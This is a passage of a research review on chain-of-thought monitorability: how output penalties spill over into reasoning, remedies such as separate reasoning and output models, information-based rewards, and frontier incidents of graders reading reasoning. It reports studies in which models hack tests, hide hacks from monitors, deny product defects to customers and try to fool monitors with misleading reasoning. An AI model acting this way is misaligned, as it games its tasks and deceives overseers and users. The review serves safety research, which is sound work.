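Training makes the model more likely to use the file without mentioning it, even though no grader has read any of the reasoning. Using the file earns the same task reward whether or not the model mentions it, so nothing discourages the model from using it.

Kaufmann and colleagues' framework should therefore be read more broadly. A reward that formally applies to the output can act as a reward on the reasoning, and it can conflict with the task even if the developer has set $R_{\text{cot}}$ to zero.

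### Separating the models and the rewards

There is a remedy for each route. Against parametric spillover, one model writes the reasoning and another writes the output, so updating the second leaves the first unchanged. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed an earlier form of this arrangement, which Drori and colleagues call "mind and face". Against conditional spillover, they leave the penalty out of the update to the reasoning, which they call reward targeting. With both remedies in place, the reasoning model, with parameters $\phi$, and the output model, with parameters $\psi$, follow different gradients:

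$$g_\phi=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_{\text{task}}(y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(z\mid x)\bigr],$$

$$g_\psi=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R_{\text{task}}(y)+R_{\text{pen}}(y))\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(y\mid x,z)\bigr].$$

In the made-up case, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1, equal to the average, so training would favor neither. Either remedy alone blocks only one route. Two separate models trained on the full reward would still produce the credits in the table, and with reward targeting in a single model, habits learned on outputs could still carry over to reasoning.

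Drori and colleagues tested the remedies on small open models in three settings, averaging ten runs of each kind. The penalty caused spillover in all three, but the remedies worked well in only two.

| Setting | What the output penalty targeted | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a puzzle answer through a program that contains the solution | Mentioning the program, or reading its code | No spillover, and the training reward stayed high |
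| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Writing the fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative mostly returned to the reasoning, with the same training reward |
| Answering a question with the help of a hint | Mentioning the hint | The reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as without a penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero |

In the hint setting, using either remedy alone also lowered the reward, contrary to the abstract's claim that the remedies improve both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. If preserving the reasoning requires giving up nearly all the reward, the monitorability tax in lost training gains is very large.

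The settings also differ in how clearly they show concealment. In the puzzle, the researchers randomized the solution, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the program. When the model kept succeeding but mentioned the program less, it must still have been reading the solution and writing less about it. The polynomial task is less clear because it can be solved with the product rule, without expanding the derivative. Some models may have switched to that method, which would be replacement rather than concealment.

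### How far the toy experiments reach

The work began as a research note, Luke Marks, Jacob Drori and colleagues' *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025). Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who later worked on the framework with Kaufmann, responded with useful caveats. The hack needed little or no reasoning, and each model trained on a single task, where it could learn narrow tricks. The researchers had also made the task impossible to solve honestly, so only hacking earned the task reward. And they had designed the output reward to cause concealment, by hiding the command from the grader and scoring only the model's explanation of it.

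Shah also questioned whether the effect was alarming. When a judge model graded the outputs, its penalty score for the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the trained model's success rate fell by 11 percentage points. That could mean rewards that cause concealment make a model less competitive, or that safety rewards do reduce the bad behavior. Marks replied that training for four times as long lowered the score to 0.05 with 87% of answers correct, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. This was a single run, but it weakens the suggestion that concealment must reduce performance. Marks added that the first penalized words they tried had produced the effect.

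Tomek Korbak raised a different doubt, that penalizing one word may make that word less likely everywhere, which would be little evidence about more complicated kinds of concealment. The runs with a judge partly address this, since the judge penalized an admission however the model phrased it. Korbak also expected spillover to shrink in larger models and in models with more training in reasoning. The later paper used more tasks and somewhat larger models, but its largest had only 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle that question.

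Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) address the concern about single tasks in *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*. They adapted four sets of multiple-choice questions in which leaked information points to the rewarded answer, but the model is instructed to ignore it. In one set, the prompt includes a user's mistaken belief, and the model earns reward for agreeing with it. They trained small Qwen models on three of the sets, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested them on the fourth set and on medical questions where agreeing with the user could cause serious harm.

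In some runs, a judge penalized any mention of the hack in the reasoning, and in others it penalized only mentions in the summary written after the reasoning. Under both penalties, models hacked at high rates on unseen tasks, and their reasoning showed few signs of it. The summary penalty had this effect even though no grader had seen the reasoning.

The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, so they show that the effect can spread, but not how often. Hadida and colleagues also moved the leaked information from a labeled block into ordinary sentences, to check whether the models had only learned a rule about the label. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained against a judge of its reasoning, concealment still carried over to the unseen set when it was the coding or leaked-score questions, but not when it was the questions about users' beliefs. The fourth case gave no clear result.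 As in the earlier experiments, none of the hacks required written reasoning.

### Rewards that never penalize disclosure

The experiments so far all penalized the model for disclosing something, either in its reasoning or in its output. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, removed that penalty and simply rewarded the wrong behavior. They trained three open models on three tasks:

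- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned reward only by exceeding it.
- **Judging.** The model scored two answers that people had liked equally, and earned more for favoring the one from Google's Gemini.
- **Coding.** The prompt asked for a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

When trained with rewards that matched the prompts, the same models showed the unwanted behavior 5% of the time on average. With mismatched rewards, they showed it in at least 93% of cases on the first two tasks and 59–67% on coding. A monitor that read the request and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these hacks on average. The models mostly reasoned about the task as the prompt described it and then did what the reward favored.

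The new behavior came from training and may never have appeared in the reasoning, so this result isn't quite concealment. On the length task, the reasoning did affect the output without revealing the hack. It often listed many topics to cover, and when Yan and Hewitt gave this reasoning to the original, untrained model, that model also wrote answers that were too long. A monitor could miss the hack because the reasoning never stated an intention to exceed the length limit.

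Removing the limit from the prompt, so that the request no longer contradicted the reward, didn't reliably help. The monitor did worse on two of the three models and better on the third, which listed more topics. Telling a model during training what the reward seemed to favor worked better, raising the share of hacks the monitor flagged to 85%, but it also caused more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward.

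Reasoning therefore may not be monitorable even when developers don't grade it or penalize disclosure in the output. But the hacks in these tasks are simple, and the model didn't need to plan them in writing. In OpenAI's frontier run, a flawed reward also led to early exits and skipped tests, but the monitor caught 95% of them. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's monitor also read the model's actions.

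### Whether to grade reasoning at all

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a cautious case for allowing such training. All alignment training rewards some imperfect measure of good behavior, and the essay quotes the researcher Neel Nanda's view that there is no fundamental reason to accept this when the measure is applied to outputs but forbid it when the measure is applied to a model's internals. The choice should depend on how well each measure resists gaming. For example, FAR.AI, a research organization, trained models against a detector that checks internal activations for signs of lying. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied over 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to its honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time.

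These figures come from activations rather than written reasoning, but they suggest that a strong enough monitor could favor replacement over concealment. A developer would still need to know how well the monitor catches hacks that nobody has identified yet. GPT-4o caught 95% of the known hacks in the frontier run, and a similarly prompted version caught almost all of the cheating in the later experiment until its verdict became part of the reward.

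Bronson Schoen, whose objection the essay also quotes, stresses that developers need a detector that wasn't used in training. A developer who trains only on outputs can still check the reasoning for problems, but one who also trains on the reasoning must rely on the model's internal activity, which is harder to interpret. Schoen also worries that developers treat a useful method as safe until someone proves otherwise.

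The essay illustrates the value of an unused detector with an example by Matt MacDermott. Suppose that only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who trains models in different ways and discards any that fail will keep a model that is aligned with probability

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5.$$

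If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test, and models can easily learn to pass it without becoming aligned, the probability stays near 10%. Discarding models is expensive, however, because only 18% pass, so the developer would need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that does. This is a development tax in Leike's sense, and for a frontier model it could be prohibitive.

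Developers can also act on a warning without penalizing the reasoning. In the frontier run, Baker and colleagues used the monitor's warnings to find and repair faulty tasks, which makes the hack impossible however the model reasons. This still puts slight pressure on the model, because hacks that the monitor misses keep earning reward. The researchers had not seen any effect from this pressure.

### One character in the reasoning and the answer

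Another argument for training reasoning concerns a model's motives more than its errors. Some models reason in the voice of the assistant that answers the user, while others reason like a detached planner working out what the assistant should say. If a user asks for a check of a business plan with a serious flaw, the first kind of model might write in its reasoning that it doesn't want her to lose her savings, while the second might write that a helpful assistant would mention the flaw. Both then give her the same honest answer and receive the same reward.

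On this argument, the reward strengthens whatever reasoning led to the answer. That would be concern for the user in the first model and skill at predicting what good behavior looks like in the second. The second model might use that skill for other aims if the situation changed. A developer who accepts this argument has a reason to train the reasoning and the output as one consistent character, by grading the reasoning or by having the model imitate many examples written in that character's voice.

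There is little evidence that reasoning in the assistant's voice makes a model's character more stable. Claude's reasoning tends to sound more like the assistant than that of OpenAI's models, and some observers also find Claude's character more stable. But Anthropic may just be better at training character, and OpenAI's models seem fairly consistent even though their reasoning often reads like a planner's notes. No experiment has varied only the voice of the reasoning and tested how the model behaves under pressure.

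Even if the argument is right, a monitor would lose information. A sentence expressing concern for the user is good evidence of a motive only if the model might have written something else. Once training rewards such sentences, a model with the intended character will write them, but a model that has only learned to sound that way may too. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, a reward for staying in character is harmless as long as the rest of training rewards things that character would do. The two rewards conflict when a flawed task rewards cheating, because an honest account of the cheating would be out of character.

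A gentler approach would train the character only on outputs written without reasoning, then check whether the character also appears in the model's reasoning. If it did, that would be some evidence that the training had changed more than the model's style of answering. But feedback spillover could produce the same result, because a model that learns to sound caring in its answers may also start to sound caring in its reasoning, whatever drives its behavior.

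## Training the chain of thought to say more about the output

Penalizing a model for admitting a hack gives it a reason to stop admitting it. A developer could instead reward a chain of thought for being informative about whatever the model does next. A model that hacks and describes the hack accurately would then get a higher reward than one that hacks after giving an innocent-looking explanation. Anwar and colleagues tested this idea and measured behavior and reasoning separately, so their results help show how much of the improvement came from the model revealing its hacks and how much came from replacing them with different solutions. In this section, "solution" means the final output, usually a program or an answer to a question.

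### Reasoning that helps predict the output

The quantity they reward is called conditional mutual information. Suppose an overseer has read the prompt and is trying to guess the model's output. The mutual information is how much better she can predict it, on average, after also reading the chain of thought. For a prompt $X$, a chain of thought $Z$ and an output $O$, it is

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(O\mid X,Z)}{\pi(O\mid X)}\right],$$

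where $\pi$ gives the model's own probabilities. It is zero if the reasoning tells her nothing about the output that she couldn't infer from the prompt.

The overseer usually cares about one property of the output, such as whether a program hacks its tests. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) call this property $Y$. They split the total information that the chain of thought $Z$ adds about the output, given the prompt $X$, into information about the property, $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, and information about everything else. Reasoning that lists a program's variable names but leaves out the hack adds to the total but not to $I(Y;Z\mid X)$. Mutual information between the chain of thought and the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. They also prove that reading the chain of thought can raise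 an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$ over reading the prompt alone. If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats (units based on natural logarithms) about hacking, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less, because it can misread the reasoning or fail to recognize a hack.

Rewarding the total makes sense when developers don't know in advance which property will matter. It requires no labeled examples of misbehavior. It also requires no monitor during training, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

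### The reward in numbers

Nobody can average over every chain of thought a model might write, so the researchers use the other attempts at the same prompt. If the model makes $n$ attempts, with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, attempt $i$ earns

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. An attempt scores well if its output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts.

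In this invented example, a model makes four attempts at a program that converts degrees to radians. To keep the numbers simple, each attempt produces either a program that uses the general formula or one that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests. The last column leaves out the division by length.

| The four chains of thought | This attempt | Chance of its output after its own reasoning | Average chance over all four | Reward |
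|---|---|---|---|---|
| All describe the formula, and hard-coding follows each one 75% of the time | Describes the formula, then hard-codes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two announce hard-coding, which follows 90% of the time; two describe the formula, and hard-coding follows 10% of the time | Announces hard-coding, then hard-codes | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.59 |
| The same four | Describes the formula, then hard-codes | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 |

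An openly described hack gets the same reward as an accurately described correct program, because the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the code. Nor does it depend on what the words mean to a person. If the chain of thought always described hard-coding when the program used the formula, and the formula when the program was hard-coded, the reward would be just as high, but a reader would be wrong about the program every time.

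Anwar and colleagues add two features to this basic reward. One is a cap at the 75th percentile of each batch, so the model gains nothing by making its most informative reasoning even more informative. Training then concentrates on the less informative three quarters of the batch.

They also limit how far training can change what a given chain of thought leads to. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, the change for one prompt and chain of thought is

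$$\chi^2=\sum_{o}\frac{\bigl(\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x,z)\bigr)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x,z)},$$

and training tries to keep its average within a budget $\epsilon$. Suppose the starting model hard-codes 75% of the time after describing the formula. If training reduced this to 10% after exactly the same text, the divergence would be about 2.25, far above the budget of 0.4 in the main coding experiment. Writing different reasoning has no such cost. The limit therefore discourages a private code, because it ties each text to the outputs that followed it in the starting model.

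### Two ways to earn the same reward

A model that hides its hacks can become more informative by disclosing them while still using them (revelation) or by no longer using them (replacement). Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of the grid of hidden and open hacks. The table gives made-up percentages for a case where the two routes are exactly balanced.

| | Ordinary solutions | Concealed hacks | Open hacks | All hacks | Information about hacking |
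|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 0.08 nats |
| After revelation | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 nats |
| After replacement | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0.56 nats |

The reasoning is equally informative in both cases, although one model hacks three times as often as the other. A developer can't tell from the reward which of these happened.

Which route a model takes depends on what it could already do. If the starting model almost never writes ordinary solutions, training can't easily shift it toward them, and the same is true of open hacks. The route also depends on the choice of limit. The limit the researchers chose leaves both routes open. A developer could instead keep the overall mix of outputs close to the starting model's, which would favor revelation by keeping the hacking rate about the same. But that limit would allow a private code, since the model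 could change which outputs follow individual chains of thought as long as the changes canceled out.

### Less hacking and more visible hacking

The coding experiment started from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had already learned to hack and to hide its hacking. Each task had two visible tests and a third that the model never saw. The earlier training had rewarded the model for passing the visible tests without triggering a monitor that read its reasoning. The researchers trained three such models and chose the one that hacked most. They then retrained it for informativeness, with no reward for correct code and none from the monitor, and tested it on 192 new tasks.

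| Model | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks caught by the monitor | False alarms on other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method (5 runs) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| No cap on rewards (4 runs) | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No limit on changes (3 runs) | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for length only (3 runs) | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

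Hacking fell by about 60 percentage points, while correct programs rose by 37 points and programs that failed even the visible tests rose by 22. The runs without the limit had the least hacking, but more than two thirds of their programs failed the visible tests, so the hacking rate alone is a misleading measure of how well they did.

The most useful figure for an overseer may be the number of hacks that get past the monitor, which fell from 85 to 17 per 100 programs. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks, the drop in hacking alone would have reduced that number to about 26. Most of the improvement therefore came from less hacking, and the rest came from the remaining hacks being more visible to the monitor.

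To find out why the code improved, the researchers had each model write programs from the other's reasoning. The table gives the share of programs that passed all the tests.

| Who wrote the reasoning | Who wrote the program | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 12.0% |
| Starting model | Retrained model | 10.8% |
| Retrained model | Starting model | 47.6% |
| Retrained model | Retrained model | 48.2% |

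Nearly all of the gain comes from changing the reasoning, and almost none from changing the programmer. The starting model could already write these programs but rarely wrote reasoning that led to them. This is strong evidence for replacement. The limit was designed to keep each text leading to the same kind of program, so the small effect of changing the programmer also shows that the limit worked.

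The hacks that remained also became easier to detect. In one task about tetrahedral numbers, the starting model gave the correct general formula in its reasoning, but its program only returned stored answers for the fifth and sixth numbers. A retrained model wrote much the same program, but stated in its reasoning that the program would return 35 and 56 for those inputs and nothing for any others.

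Anwar and colleagues made two comparisons to check whether detection rose only because the retrained model had kept the kinds of hack that are easy to spot. On tasks where both models hacked, the monitor caught 37.8% of the retrained model's hacks and less than 2% of the starting model's. Among hacks that tested for a specific visible input, which made up 97% of the starting model's hacks, it caught 42.4% of the retrained model's and 1.4% of the starting model's. The retrained model's chain of thought therefore did reveal more about its hacks, though the monitor still missed most of them.

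A judge model also compared each program with the plan in its reasoning, and the share that matched rose from 6.8% to 78.6%. In that sample, the monitor caught 65 of the 88 hacks whose reasoning matched the program, but only 6 of the 56 whose reasoning didn't.

### A customer-support agent that hid defects

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels showed in *Training on Documents about Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation* (2026) that a model can learn concealment from documents alone, without any reward acting on its chain of thought. They trained it first on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers, then on others describing a monitor that would read its reasoning and a threat of shutdown if it was caught.

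Anwar and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, and retrained it for informativeness. Before retraining, the model denied a known defect 55.6% of the time when asked about it, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After retraining, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. It admitted the defect in 74.6% of cases, up from 17.3%. Detection improved about as much in scenarios where the model gave some false denials both before and after retraining, so the improvement doesn't come from a change in which scenarios prompted false denials.

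The reward does not score honesty. But the model almost always admitted defects before it read the documents, so honest answers were probably still easy to elicit. The final denial rate is also uncertain because it averages two runs that differed considerably. The rate fell to 14.1% after 500 training steps, then rose again by step 700.

The limit on changes may have slowed the recovery by preserving the model's habit of denying defects. Without the limit, the model admitted defects every time, although its chains of thought became more than twice as long.

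### Restoring reasoning lost to compression

In a third experiment, the researchers first rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for short correct answers, which cut the median length of its reasoning on graduate-level science questions from 881 tokens to 261. A judge model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

Retraining for informativeness raised the rating to 3.66 and the median length to 384 tokens, recovering 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%. The underlying changes in the rating were fairly small, and the average never fell below about 3.5.

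Retraining didn't reduce accuracy, so the monitorability tax here is extra computing at the time of use. On the science questions, compression had lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 44.3%, and retraining raised it to 46.6%. In mathematics the three figures were 77.9%, 58.8% and 64.2%. The model that had never gone through compression stayed about as accurate after the same retraining, but its median reasoning on the science questions became 44% longer, while its rating rose only from 3.79 to 3.84.

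### Longer reasoning and copied answers

Longer reasoning may explain much of the gain in the compression experiment, where a reward for length alone raised the rating slightly more than the full method did, and produced longer reasoning. Length doesn't explain much of the gain in the coding experiment. The researchers matched the average lengths, at 233 and 237 tokens, and the monitor caught 3.9% of hacks after training with the reward for length, compared with 37.4% after the full method.

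Tests with harmful requests are further evidence against length as the explanation. A monitor read part of a chain of thought and predicted whether the model would give an unsafe answer. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, retraining shortened the reasoning but raised the monitor's accuracy from 63.8% to 74.6%, with safe and unsafe answers weighted equally. Mainly, the model less often seemed to be planning to comply before it gave a safe answer. The share of partial chains of thought that gave this false impression fell from 68.8% to 23.6%.

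The model could also make its output predictable by copying it into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found copied passages in about a third of the retrained coding model's chains of thought. Deleting these passages lowered the detection of hacks only from 37.4% to 35.6%. In chains of thought with no copying, detection was 27.3%, still far above the starting model's 1.4%.

The reward itself doesn't rule out this shortcut. When the researchers replaced the retrained model's reasoning with the bare answer on 50 science questions, the average reward was slightly higher, though well within the margin of error. Something other than the basic reward must therefore be keeping the reasoning intact, perhaps the model's earlier training or the limit on changes.

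### Rewarding the monitor's accuracy

A more direct approach is to reward the model whenever a monitor reaches the right verdict about it. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues tried this in *Reasoning under Pressure* (2025). Anwar and colleagues describe the gains as "limited and inconsistent" and suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

The same approach did much better in Anwar and colleagues' earlier paper, which trained models on tasks with a loophole and also rewarded them for not triggering the monitor. In the coding task, a program only had to pass two visible tests. In the mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the task of translating theorems into Lean, any statement that compiled counted, even an empty one. The table shows how often the trained models did the real task and how often the monitor judged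 them correctly.

| Rewards | Code: correct | Code: monitor right | Math: correct | Math: monitor right | Lean: correct | Lean: monitor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole and monitor only | 25.4% | 28.5% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Also monitor accuracy | 79.3% | 94.4% | 25.6% | 94.4% | 31.9% | 80.8% |
| Also mutual information | 71.2% | 88.9% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 23.3% | 51.2% |
| Real task only | 78.3% | 92.1% | 23.6% | 90.2% | 34.1% | 78.7% |

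Rewarding the monitor's accuracy matched or beat rewarding mutual information in every column. But it requires knowing which outputs are hacks, and a developer who knows that could reward the real task instead, which worked about as well. Mutual information is more useful when nobody can label the hacks reliably. The Lean task most resembles that situation, because there is no easy and fully reliable way to check that a translation keeps the theorem's meaning, but mutual information was least effective on that task.

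Models rewarded for information did the real task 5 to 11 percentage points less often than models rewarded only for that task. The models rewarded for information were also learning from a faulty reward, so the gap isn't purely a monitorability tax. In a cleaner test, the researchers added the information reward to the real coding reward for a smaller model. Some settings reduced the share of correct programs, but careful tuning mostly avoided this.

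### Models that know how they are graded

None of the models in these main experiments were told what the reward measured, so Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B while training it on science questions. Under the ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when a single sentence in the prompt explained that the evaluator favored reasoning that made the answer predictable. A judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of attempts, and the reasoning stayed readable. The researchers conclude that current models rarely game the reward, although copying the answer became common once the prompt described the evaluator.

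Private codes are a more serious problem, since the reward depends on what the model can predict from its own reasoning. In another test, a model with 3 billion parameters had to solve simple equations while convincing the monitor that it would get them wrong. With the information reward added, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs and explained its work clearly. In three others, it partly succeeded in fooling the monitor, sometimes by writing errors into its reasoning and then ignoring them. In the remaining run, its reasoning became too strange for the monitor to follow. That run had by far the highest mutual information, but the model also failed to solve the equations. Having the monitor's model calculate the probabilities would remove the reward for such a code, but the researchers left this for later work.

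The limit in the later paper should discourage new codes, but Anwar and colleagues say it offers no guarantee. They also checked whether retraining had made a model better at controlling its reasoning on request, which could help it hide things. Adjusted for length, the compressed model's rate of following such instructions was about 6% before retraining and 6–7% afterwards.

They have not shown how long the gains last. If a developer retrains a model for informativeness and then continues ordinary training on tasks that contain loopholes, the later training could undo the effect. A model that is actively trying to evade monitoring might also respond differently from the models tested. As models get better at solving problems without writing anything down, they may have less need to put the relevant information in their reasoning.

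### Steps that look important

Even reasoning that predicts the output well may not show a reader which steps produced it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made a mistake in setting up the problem, and later that it might have misplaced point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, while the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

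To measure this, the researchers stopped a model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from there, and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points with high confidence. In their main test, on a small model solving math problems, only 1.8% of steps qualified.

Du and colleagues asked other models to find these steps by reading. Models without special training did poorly, though larger ones did better. Models trained for the task did much better when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential, about the most that noise in the measurements allowed. When the final answer was right, the figure was only 8–16%, though noise would have allowed about 72%. Part of the difference may come from an easy clue, since the model often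 settled on a wrong answer only in the step that stated it.

The other steps can still be useful. A calculation can be essential to a proof yet have no measured effect, because the model would have done it in every continuation anyway. An overseer needs that calculation to check the proof. But even when every sentence is clear, an overseer can't reliably tell from reading the chain of thought which steps changed the model's answer.

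Anwar and colleagues used a version of this measure to test whether their training made reasoning matter more. For the compressed model, the share of chains of thought with at least one consequential passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the margins of error overlap widely. Rewarding length alone raised the share to 43.9%.

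## What developers have measured in frontier models

Most of the controlled training experiments on chains of thought used small open models, and developers seldom run them on frontier models, the most capable and most expensive ones. But Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed training runs in which the scoring process accidentally had access to a model's reasoning, and OpenAI now regularly publishes measurements of monitorability. "Solution" again means the final program, answer or action.

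### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and no production model came from it.

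During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the solution features track the number of hacks, these percentages mean that every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly described ones fell only from 89 to 80. The vocabulary of hacking fell by more than half, a much larger drop than in open hacking. The model may have described some hacks in milder words, or stopped mentioning hacks that it considered and rejected. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have missed the rise in hacking.

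This probably happened because the penalty conflicted with the task reward, as it did when Baker and colleagues produced the same pattern on purpose.

After Google stopped showing the grader the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This is good evidence that the exposure caused the fall in mentions. It is not evidence that the exposure caused the rise in hacking, which often increases in ordinary training too. The sizes of the effects are uncertain because there was only one run of each kind. The result shows that the problem can arise by accident in a developer's own training, but not how large the effect would be in a full production run.

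### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

A technical error at Anthropic affected the training of three released models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company disclosed that the error had exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. According to a line quoted by a reader of the post discussed next, the error was limited to three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

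*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes this error and two others. An earlier error had let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that the repetition matters more than any single error. A company that plans to rely on safety tests has to know which signals its training has already used.

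Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in the 4.6 models would have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks. One suggestion is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of all examples contain reasoning, the chance of seeing none in the sample is about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error was so rare that the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. To catch errors that rare, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes.

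Redwood also credits Anthropic for the disclosures and notes that the company's risk report doesn't rely much on monitoring the chain of thought. Keeping the reasoning monitorable was therefore not a top priority for Anthropic, and Redwood doesn't consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work.

How much damage the exposure did is unknown. A reward function that receives the reasoning may ignore it, or may score it in a way that doesn't conflict with the task. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects feedback spillover, because Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its answers and sometimes reasons in the answer itself. He also expects pressure on the reasoning to mostly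 change what a model writes when it doesn't need to write anything, rather than how much it can work out silently.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. But OpenAI discovered, using a new automated system, that graders had read the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI's finding doesn't contradict Google's result, because showing graders the reasoning should have little effect unless their scores often depended on its content.

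### A score for monitorability

To look for such damage, a developer needs a way to measure monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed one for OpenAI in December 2025. Their 13 evaluations cover 24 environments and are of three types:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
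- **Process.** The task has only a few valid routes, such as a problem that requires one of two theorems, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The researchers can reliably measure some property of the output, such as whether a program hacks its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks and clears 80% of honest programs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.25. Like separate measures of completeness and soundness, the score can't rise just because the monitor has become more suspicious or more lenient.

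Interventions need an extra step, because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons of its own. The researchers therefore run each problem 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 6 times without the hint and 24 times with it. The hint's estimated effect is

$$\widehat{TE}=\hat p_1-\hat p_0=0.8-0.2=0.6,$$

so it accounts for about 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the hinted answers. A monitor shouldn't be expected to find the hint's influence in the other 25%.

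OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and outputs in almost every setting, and longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. One exception was a test of whether models shift their moral judgments to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

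Asking the models a follow-up question, such as whether they had used the hint, improved monitoring further. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning that the question prompted. Monitors that saw only the models' replies improved less, so the models revealed less in their answers than in their reasoning.

OpenAI also applied the tests at intervals during two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and didn't materially fall afterwards. The company describes these as only two data points and leaves open how monitorability would change in much larger runs.

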